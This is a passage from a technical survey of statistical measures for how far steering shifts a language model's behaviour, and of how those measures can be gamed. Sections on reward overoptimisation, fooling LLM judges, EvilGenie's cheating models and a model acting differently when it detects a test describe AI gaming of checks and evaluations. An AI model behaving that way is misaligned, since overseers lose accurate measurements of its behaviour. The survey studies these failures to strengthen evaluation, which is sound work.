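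A fast rate of convergence also doesn't guarantee that a test will detect a change. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) distinguish between estimating a distance accurately and determining whether it is zero in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*. The noise in MMD may stay small as traits are added, but the distance a test has to detect can shrink. They show that the power of kernel and distance tests falls polynomially with the number of dimensions when the true difference doesn't become easier to detect as dimensions are added.

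For example, suppose all traits are independent and normally distributed, and steering raises one of them by one standard deviation. The KL divergence is 0.5 nats however many other traits are in the table. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of √(2d), close to the typical distance between two rows, the squared MMD is 0.052 for five traits and 0.0045 for 67. The noise in the unbiased estimate also falls, but only to about 30% of its level with five traits, so detecting the same shift with 67 traits takes about 3.5 times as many outputs.

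A change in correlation is much harder to detect this way. With 67 traits, the squared MMD for that mean shift is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise at about 60 outputs per version. If steering raises the correlation between two traits from 0 to 0.8, reaching the same ratio takes about 12,000 outputs. Someone who knew which pair to check could compute the correlation directly and see the change in a few dozen outputs. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) describes a similar problem with a distance-based test of independence. In high dimensions, the test has essentially no power when two sets of variables are related nonlinearly but each pair is uncorrelated.

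Kernels designed for the data can need far fewer samples. Gao and colleagues detected most altered models with 250 answers, using a kernel that compares the tokens at each position.

### Sample-size bias in image metrics

People who evaluate image generators ran into the same problem earlier. They usually compare real and generated images with the Fréchet distance, which uses the means and covariances of 2,048 features from an image classifier. Sampling error in those means and covariances makes the estimate too high, so a generator seems to improve as they draw more images from it. To avoid this, they usually fix the number of images, often at 50,000.

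The same formula gives large noise floors for steering. For two unsteered samples with 67 uncorrelated, standardised traits, the squared Fréchet distance is about

2d/n + d(d + 1)/(2n)

where d is the number of traits. The first term comes from errors in the means and the second from errors in the covariances. With 384 outputs in each sample, the distance is about 2.5, although nothing has changed. A real shift of one standard deviation in one trait would give a distance of only 1. Even with 10,000 outputs, the floor is about 0.5, and nearly all of it comes from the covariances.

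Using the same number of samples for each steering method doesn't completely remove the bias from comparisons between them, because more varied outputs give noisier estimates of the mean and covariance. A method that makes answers more varied can therefore seem to move the model further than it does.

The Kernel Inception Distance, an alternative for images, is a squared MMD with a cubic polynomial kernel on the same features. Its standard estimate is unbiased, so small samples make it noisy but don't raise its average. The kernel isn't characteristic, so the distance misses some differences between distributions.

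### Empty cells in a KL estimate

Trait-score KL requires an estimate of how common each score or combination of scores is. With K possible scores and n outputs, the KL between a sample and the distribution it came from averages about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. For a single five-point trait and 1,000 outputs, this bias is about 0.002 nats, or 0.004 if the researcher estimates both distributions from samples of that size.

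The joint distribution of five traits with five levels each has 3,125 cells. If all cells are equally likely, a sample of 1,000 outputs leaves about 73% of them empty, and the KL divergence between the sample and its source is about 1.35 nats. This sampling error is more than three times the 0.37 nats produced by raising flattery from 50% to 90% of replies.

The KL between two samples is almost certainly infinite unless the researcher adds a small number to every count, and with so many empty cells, the choice of number largely determines the result. Between two unsteered samples of 1,000 outputs, the average KL is about 0.15 nats if the researcher adds 1 to every count and 3.4 nats if they add 0.01. Adding 1 gives a lower KL partly because it makes both distributions look nearly uniform, which also hides real changes.

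A statistical model with fewer parameters reduces the bias. If the researcher treats the scores as normally distributed, the bias against a known source is approximately the number of parameters divided by 2n, where n is the number of outputs. Five traits have 20 means, variances and covariances, so the bias is 0.01 nats with 1,000 outputs. With 67 traits there are 2,345 parameters, and the bias is back above 1 nat. The normal approximation also misses any change that leaves the means and covariances the same.

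Output KL avoids the problem because it uses the models' probabilities instead of counts. Its sampling error depends on how much the log ratio varies between replies, not on how many traits the researcher measures.

### How precise is a correlation?

The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n. When comparing correlations between two tables, the standard error of the difference is √2 times larger, because both correlations are uncertain. The last column of this table applies the Bonferroni correction for the 2,211 pairs that 67 traits form.

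| Outputs in each table | Standard error of one correlation | Standard error of a change | Change needed to stand out among 2,211 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.28 | more than 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

With 25 outputs, the jump from 0 to 0.8 in the warmth and flattery example would be clear if the researcher had chosen that pair in advance, but not if they had found it by searching every pair. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 in a pair chosen in advance, they would need about 400 independent outputs in each table.

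The same errors affect comparisons of whole matrices. With 100 outputs in each table, the correlations of two unsteered samples differ by a root mean square of about 0.14. Adding more traits makes that figure more stable but doesn't reduce it.

### A ceiling set by 263 people

When researchers compare a model with people, the human sample has a noise floor too. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) asked 37 models to answer a 68-item workplace questionnaire as particular Lithuanian employees, given only each person's background, such as age, job and type of organisation. They scored the simulated answers from 0 to 1, using a weighted average of five comparisons with answers from 263 real employees. The distribution of answers and the correlations between items each had a weight of 25%.

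To find a realistic maximum, they scored a held-out group of 53 people against others in the human sample. The group scored only 0.825, so even real answers from the right population fell well short of 1. The best model scored 0.814, close to the human group's score.

The components show where the human sample was too small:

| Answers compared with the human data | Distribution of answers | Correlations between items | Overall score |
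|---|---|---|---|
| 53 held-out people | 0.981 | 0.762 | 0.825 |
| 100 people, compared with all 263 | 0.996 | 0.923 | 0.886 |
| Best model, 100 simulated people | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.814 |

With 53 people, the distributions of answers were almost right, but the correlations were still far off. The best model matched the held-out people on correlations but was much worse on the distribution of answers. It made up most of the difference by reproducing an indirect effect in the human data, in which attitudes to change were related to performance through work engagement.

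Neither human score is a strict upper limit. The 100 people are part of the 263 they are compared with, which raises their score. A simple statistical model fitted to all 263 people scored 0.936, higher than either group of real people, because it was scored on the same data it was fitted to. A fairer version, fitted to the other 163 people, scored 0.824. Williams and colleagues used survey data whose two halves agreed almost perfectly, which shows how much higher the human baseline can be with a larger survey and averaged answers.

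Small samples can also hide real differences between methods. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė rescored the statistical model and the best language model at different sample sizes, using only distributions, correlations and reliability. Both scored 0.69 with 10 simulated people, but with 200 the statistical model scored 0.82 and the language model 0.74.

A test of reasoning effort shows how a noise floor can change a conclusion. Giving six models more time to reason changed their average scores on a questionnaire's scales by a mean of 0.21 in standardised units. Repeating the questionnaire without changing anything shifted the scores by about 0.09, which is the noise floor. Only two of the six models were clearly above it, at 0.31 and 0.37, so the mean across all six makes the effect look more general than the data support.

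### Testing while the outputs come in

The calculations so far assume that the researcher chooses the sample size in advance. The test by Richter and colleagues checks the evidence after each batch and stops as soon as there is enough. Both versions of the model answer the same prompts, and a scorer rates each answer. A small neural network φ then turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. Its training on earlier batches pushes these numbers higher for the original model than for the changed one. For each new prompt, the researcher multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by

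(1 + φ(score before) − φ(score after)) / exp(ε)

where ε is the largest distance that the researcher is willing to tolerate. The total is like the wealth of a gambler who bets that the model has changed by more than ε.

This test uses the "neural-net distance", the largest difference in average output between the two distributions that any network φ of the chosen design can produce. MMD has the same form but uses functions limited by a kernel. If the neural-net distance is at most ε, the top of the fraction averages at most 1 + ε. Since exp(ε) is at least 1 + ε, the total doesn't grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often the researcher checks. If the model has changed more than the tolerance allows and φ has learned to tell the versions apart, the total grows exponentially. At a typical growth of 3% per prompt, it reaches 20 after about 100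 prompts.

Richter and colleagues first tested for any change, with ε set to zero. They fine-tuned three open models on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each during training. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, with up to 2,000 prompts per run. For versions that had moved further, the test needed fewer prompts, often only hundreds.

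They also compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The test gave a false alarm in one of 24 runs for Llama 3 and in none for the other two models. Repeating a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test after every batch gave two false alarms in 24 runs for two of the models. Repeated testing is known to raise the false alarm rate, but one or two extra alarms are weak evidence of how much it did here.

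They set the tolerance at 0.0038, which was how far the toxicity scores moved when they changed only Llama 3's sampling settings, such as the temperature. In every run at this tolerance, the test detected all five versions that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as translation or turning code into text. It detected them less often as the tolerance rose towards each version's actual distance from the original.

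The seven variants were the original model with changed sampling settings, five fine-tuned versions and an "uncensored" model. Mean toxicity, Wasserstein distance and neural-net distance gave a consistent picture of how far each had moved. Surprisingly, one of the versions trained on unrelated tasks, not the uncensored model, was the most toxic and the furthest from the original. The agreement between the measures is less surprising, because when a single trait mostly rises, the Wasserstein distance is close to the change in the mean. This agreement is not evidence that the three would agree on several traits or on a change in correlation.

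The neural-net distance also depends on how much data the network gets. For two of the more heavily fine-tuned versions, the estimate kept rising all the way up to the full set of prompts. A small sample tends to make this distance too low because the network finds less of the difference, whereas it makes an ordinary estimate of Wasserstein distance too high. Adding random noise to the toxicity scores slowed detection, but the test eventually reached the same detection rates.

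The version without a tolerance can take several trait scores at once. With a tolerance, the researcher can set one limit for the joint distance, but not a separate limit for each trait. Richter and colleagues suggest running several tests in parallel with a Bonferroni correction.

### Showing that a shift is small

A test can miss a change because the sample is too small. In a second experiment, Richter and colleagues compared translations from two larger models. They set the tolerance to the size of the change caused by adding example translations to the prompt. The test found no difference beyond this tolerance in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. But it starts by assuming that the distance is within the tolerance, so this result could mean either that the difference was acceptable or that the sample was too small.

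In an equivalence test, the researcher instead assumes that the distance is at least some margin θ, and concludes that it is smaller than θ only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption. For a single trait, the researcher can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the mean shift lies entirely between −θ and θ, which is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With a margin of 0.1, an interval from −0.05 to 0.08 supports the conclusion that the mean shift is small, but an interval from −0.3 to 0.4 does not, even though it includes zero.

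In *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, Liu and Gandy (2026) extend this to whole distributions with MMD. Their more reliable test concludes that two distributions are equivalent if

MMD between the samples + η < θ

Here η allows for sampling error. It is the 95th percentile of the sum of two distances, each between a sample and the distribution it came from. The researcher estimates η by randomly reweighting the outputs. By the triangle inequality, the true MMD can't exceed the measured MMD plus those two distances, so a researcher using the test wrongly concludes equivalence at most about 5% of the time in large samples.

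A simpler version assumes that the estimate of squared MMD is normally distributed. This assumption fails when the true distance is close to zero, as it is near a small margin. In simulations with an analogous kernel distance and 200 samples, the normal version gave false findings of equivalence too often near the margin, especially when the margin was small. The reweighting version controlled the error rate but was less likely to detect equivalence when it existed. Liu and Gandy found the same pattern with MMD on images of handwritten digits when they mixed 3s into a set of 1s.

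Choosing the margin is harder. Liu and Gandy suggest the smallest margin at which two identical distributions would pass the test with a chosen probability, such as 80%. For a single normally distributed trait and a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of one standard deviation, that margin corresponds to a mean shift of about 0.8 standard deviations with 100 outputs in each sample, and about 0.24 with 1,000. A test of the mean alone could use margins of 0.41 and 0.13 standard deviations at those sample sizes, but it would not rule out a change in the distribution's shape.

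A margin chosen this way depends on the sample size, so two models can pass as equivalent in a small study despite a shift that users would notice. Choosing the margin first is safer, for example by using the MMD measured for a change that people have judged harmless, and then collecting enough outputs to test it.

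## How each measure can be gamed

A company that sells a steering method has a reason to overstate how far it moves the model, because a large distance makes the method look powerful, while a developer who promises that the model is otherwise unchanged has a reason to understate the side effects. Dividing the intended change by the side effects, as Siu and colleagues did, gives a developer a reason to do both, since either one raises the score.

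A measure can be gamed by accident. If a developer tries 50 steering vectors and keeps the one with the best score, or trains a model on the score, the process will favour anything that improves the score, including exploiting flaws in the measure that nobody has noticed. For example, when Chang and colleagues trained a model on steering error, it got much better at moving the requested distance but no better at avoiding side effects.

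### Inflating or shrinking each distance

Measures that compare one trait at a time miss any change that leaves each trait's distribution the same. Suppose 5% of an unsteered model's replies are insulting, whatever the prompt. After steering, the model insults 10% of users who criticise it and nobody else. If half the prompts contain criticism, the overall rate is still 5%. Training that penalises only changes in the overall rate would allow this. A joint distance between the two tables can miss it too, unless the researcher compares replies to the same prompts.

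Besides choosing the scale of each trait, a developer can inflate a joint Wasserstein distance by adding columns that measure the same thing. If steering raises warmth by one standard deviation, the distance is 1. Adding columns for friendliness, kindness and affection that rise by the same amount doubles it to 2. A developer can shrink a measure that averages over traits by adding traits that steering doesn't affect. In the earlier entanglement example, a 20-point side effect on one of 16 scores gave a value of 5. Adding 48 scores that don't move would cut that value to 2.5.

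The bandwidth is the easiest MMD setting to exploit. If steering turns every rating of 3 into a 4, the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel is 2.0 at a bandwidth of 0.25 and 0.04 at a bandwidth of 5. Someone promoting the steering method could report the first figure, and someone playing down a side effect could report the second. The narrow bandwidth can also make a large side effect look like a small one, because a one-point shift already brings the squared MMD almost to its maximum.

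A change of style can easily inflate output KL, as in the earlier example where a new opening word produced 4.5 nats. Reporting the average per token and making the replies longer can shrink it. If both versions of the model add the same 450-token disclaimer to a 50-token reply, the average falls from 0.09 nats per token to 0.009.

### From one in a million to one in a hundred

Suppose a judge rates how dangerous each reply is from 1 to 5. Before steering, one reply in a million scores 5 and the rest score 1. After steering, one in a hundred scores 5. The table compares this with a harmless change, in which replies with bullet points score 2 instead of 1 and their share rises from 50% to 70%.

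| Measure | Dangerous replies | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the mean | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Order-1 Wasserstein | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Order-2 Wasserstein | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Squared MMD, one-hot kernel | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| KL(after‖before) | 0.082 nats | 0.082 nats |
| KL(before‖after) | 0.010 nats | 0.087 nats |

Dangerous replies have become 10,000 times as common, so a service that sends a million replies a day would send 10,000 dangerous ones instead of one. Yet no measure in the table gives this change a higher value than it gives the bullet points. All of them average over outputs, so a change that affects 1% of replies has little weight. KL includes the 10,000-fold increase only as its logarithm, which is 9.2. A sample of 100 steered replies also has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous ones.

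The direction of KL also matters. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that when training adds a new kind of behaviour, KL(before‖after), which puts the original model first, has an upper limit that depends only on how common the behaviour is afterwards. If dangerous replies had started at one in a trillion, KL(before‖after) would be only 0.010 nats, while KL(after‖before) would be 0.22. Many studies of side effects put the unsteered model first, which makes them less sensitive to rare new behaviour.

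Steering can also be measured by assigning each kind of reply a penalty and comparing the average penalty before and after. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) recommends this alongside Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can't show whether a change is desirable. If a dangerous reply has a penalty of 1,000 and other replies, including those with bullet points, have none, then steering that raises the rate of dangerous replies from one in a million to one in a hundred raises the average penalty from 0.001 to 10. But this measure can also be gamed through the choice of penalties.

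### Optimising under a KL limit

Developers often train a language model to score well on a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply. The reward model makes mistakes, so developers usually limit the KL between the trained model and the original. They hope that a model that stays close to the original can't exploit those mistakes much.

A simpler way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. Researchers used to give its KL from the original model as log n − (n−1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true value when the model is very unlikely to repeat a reply. But if a model has only two possible replies, equally likely, the true KL never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats) however large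 n is, while the formula gives 3.86 nats at n = 128. The formula can therefore overstate how far a model has moved.

Behaviour can change a great deal within 3.86 nats. Suppose 1% of a model's replies flatter the user, and the reward model scores flattering replies higher but scores replies equally otherwise. The highest-scoring of 128 replies is then flattering 72% of the time, at a KL of about 2.75 nats, which is less than the 4.5 nats from the new opening word.

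Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation continues. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones. With d = √KL, the gold reward followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

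Here α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. The smaller model's score keeps rising well after the gold reward has started to fall.

Reinforcement learning increased KL much more than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimised. They point out that some changes raise KL without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, while a well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL. Adding a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold reward at a given KL, although this result may depend on the training settings.

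Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the KL budget should depend on the reward model's training data. In their model, the true quality of replies is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the real gain is at most

σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of preference comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), a larger budget doesn't raise the limit on the real gain, but it does give the model more room to exploit errors. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this threshold by only about 0.69 nats. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted square-root pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models, and it explained 97 to 99% of the variation.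 The same reasoning suggests that a trait judge trained on few labelled examples can support only a limited search for better steering.

A KL limit can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a model can then reach any average reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero, without its replies getting any better.

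For example, suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t². A model can raise its average reward by about 20 if errors above 1,000 occur once in 100 replies instead of once in a million. The KL divergence is then 0.08 nats, the same as for the dangerous replies. The reward rises by the same amount if errors above a million occur once in 100,000 replies instead of once in a trillion, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats.

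If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, optimising with a weaker KL penalty does lead to better replies. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. In one of them, a search for high-scoring text found a reply so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026. Ratings on a fixed scale are also safe from this kind of failure, because Pinsker's inequality limits how far the average can rise. With a KL of 0.08 nats, an average five-point rating can rise by at most 0.8 points. The failure could affect scores without a maximum, such as the amount of money an agent loses.

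Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose limiting the Rényi divergence instead:

D(P‖Q) = 1/(a − 1) × log( Σ P(y)^a / Q(y)^(a−1) )

The Rényi divergence of order a approaches KL as a approaches 1, and higher orders give more weight to large probability ratios. With the steered model as the first argument, the order-2 divergence is 4.6 nats for the dangerous replies and 0.15 for the bullet points, whereas KL is the same for both. But the order-2 divergence is also 4.6 nats for the new opening word, so it doesn't separate dangerous changes from harmless ones.

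In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave a reward model artificially heavy tails by raising its scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. They then used a stronger reward model to score the trained models. These scores rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off with a Rényi penalty. Both penalties had the same weight, but Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

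### How image generators beat the Fréchet distance

FID, the usual version of the Fréchet distance for images, takes its features from Inception, a classifier trained on the labelled photographs in ImageNet.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, lowered FID without changing the generator. They generated 250,000 images and sampled 50,000 of them, with weights chosen to minimise FID. It fell by 42 to 72% across five datasets, with no clear improvement in the images. The distance fell by only 4 to 11% when they recomputed it with features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The Kernel Inception Distance, which is a squared MMD, was just as easy to lower, even though the weights were not directly optimised for it.

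FID can be gamed because its features mostly reflect ImageNet's categories. ImageNet has no category for human faces, so the FID of generated portraits depended heavily on things like seat belts and bow ties. The same flaw can distort results by accident. The generator Projected FastGAN had about the same FID as StyleGAN2, although people judged its faces to be worse. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues believe it learned to reproduce ImageNet-like details because its training used a network that had already learned ImageNet's categories.

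Later work optimised the distance directly. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, trained a generator on FID and reached 0.72, lower than the 1.68 for real photographs outside the reference set. The generated images were still easy to tell from real ones. In *AdvFD*, a similar experiment, further training improved the distance in Inception's features by 29.4% but worsened it by 8.5% in CLIP's. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, adjusted 512 images of random noise to match the mean and covariance of real images' features. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for the same number of real images.

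FID can also get worse when image quality improves. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) describes this happening when a generator takes more steps to produce each image. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that resizing and JPEG compression affect FID, and that in extreme cases degrading the images improves the score.

Researchers have responded mainly by using more than one set of features. Yang and colleagues divide a generator's distance by the distance for real photographs in each of six feature spaces, then average the ratios. Real photographs score 1 on this measure, and their best generator scored 1.89. *AdvFD* adds a feature network that keeps learning during training to find differences the fixed networks miss. Trait scores can be gamed in the same way as image features, because a distance between two score tables reflects only the differences the scorer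 detects.

### Weaknesses that all four measures share

A judging model can be easy to fool. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges on answers with no content, such as the word "Solution", and found that some accepted them as correct up to 80% of the time. A model in training can find such a weakness by chance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict whether it will from how often the model already writes a given kind of empty answer and how often the judge accepts it. For one judge, two kinds of empty answer would have earned fewer than 0.17 rewards per training step, which the researchers considered too few to be worth testing in training.

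Judges can be reliable on clear-cut tasks. In *EvilGenie* (2025), GPT-5 checked whether models had cheated on programming problems. On the unambiguous problems, it wrongly flagged one solution as cheating and caught all the cheating the researchers knew of. They caution that cheating is probably easier to spot in contest problems than in large codebases.

Output KL doesn't need a judge, but it depends on the prompts, so a developer can choose prompts that give the result they want. If steering affects only half of all prompts, testing on just those prompts doubles the average effect, and testing on just the others reduces it to zero. Choosing traits after seeing the results is just as misleading. Suppose a researcher scores 67 unrelated traits on 100 independent outputs before and after steering, and no trait really changes. The largest apparent increase will still average about a third of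 a standard deviation.

A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Suppose steering raises flattery from 50% to 90% of replies in ordinary use. During the evaluation, the model detects signs of a test on 90% of prompts and flatters in only 50% of those replies, so the measured rate is 54%. Wasserstein distance and MMD fall to a tenth of their values in ordinary use, and KL(after‖before) falls from 0.37 nats to 0.003. More samples from the same test won't correct this. Prompts taken from real conversations may be harder to recognise as a test, but they don't guarantee that the model behaves normally.

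### Defences and their limits

Researchers can commit to a measure by publishing the prompts, traits, scaling, kernel and direction of KL before they sample any steered outputs. This stops them from trying ten bandwidths and reporting the most convenient one, but it also makes it easier for a developer to train against the measure.

Keeping some traits and judges out of the steering process makes this kind of training easier to detect, as CLIP's features did for image generators. But the held-out judge must have different weaknesses from the judges used in steering. In the resampling experiment by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, the distance also fell by 17 to 42% when measured with a second network's features, because that network was also trained on ImageNet. Two judges built from the same language model could similarly share flaws. A held-out judge also stops being useful if developers repeatedly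 use its scores to choose between versions of a model.

Using several measures makes it harder to exploit what any one of them misses. Chen combines six statistics, four of them from Gaussian kernels at two bandwidths, and checks the result with a permutation test. Noise images that had scored well on FID scored 17.2 on the combined measure, compared with 0.86 for real images, and none of 499 random relabellings scored as high as the noise. But distances computed from one table of trait scores all depend on the same judge and prompts, and all omit the same traits. Computing many measures also lets a developer publish only the favourable results, unless they commit to publishing them all.

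Researchers can report the frequency of rare and severe behaviour directly instead of relying on an average distance. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely reply to each, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when it gave 10,000 random replies to each. Llama answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B with small samples, but more once each request had over 1,000 replies.

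At this scale, a judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests, even if every reply were safe. Olmo-3-7B had a flagged reply for only 17.9% of requests, so judge error probably doesn't explain most of Llama's figure, unless the judge is much less accurate on Llama's replies.

Direct counting also takes many replies when a behaviour is rare. If none of n independent replies shows the behaviour, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million replies. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by using activation steering to make a model more harmful, then sampling from the steered version. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. Their estimates matched those from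 direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Like output KL, this method requires the probabilities of whole replies.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a test set to much larger numbers of queries. The forecasts were often accurate, but they depend on the extremes following the same pattern beyond the test data.

A developer can still game a tail rate by choosing the prompts. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that estimates of how often models use extreme amounts of computing resources varied substantially with the set of prompts. A tail rate also covers only the behaviour the researcher has defined, so a count of dangerous instructions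 wouldn't show that a model had started to leak passwords.
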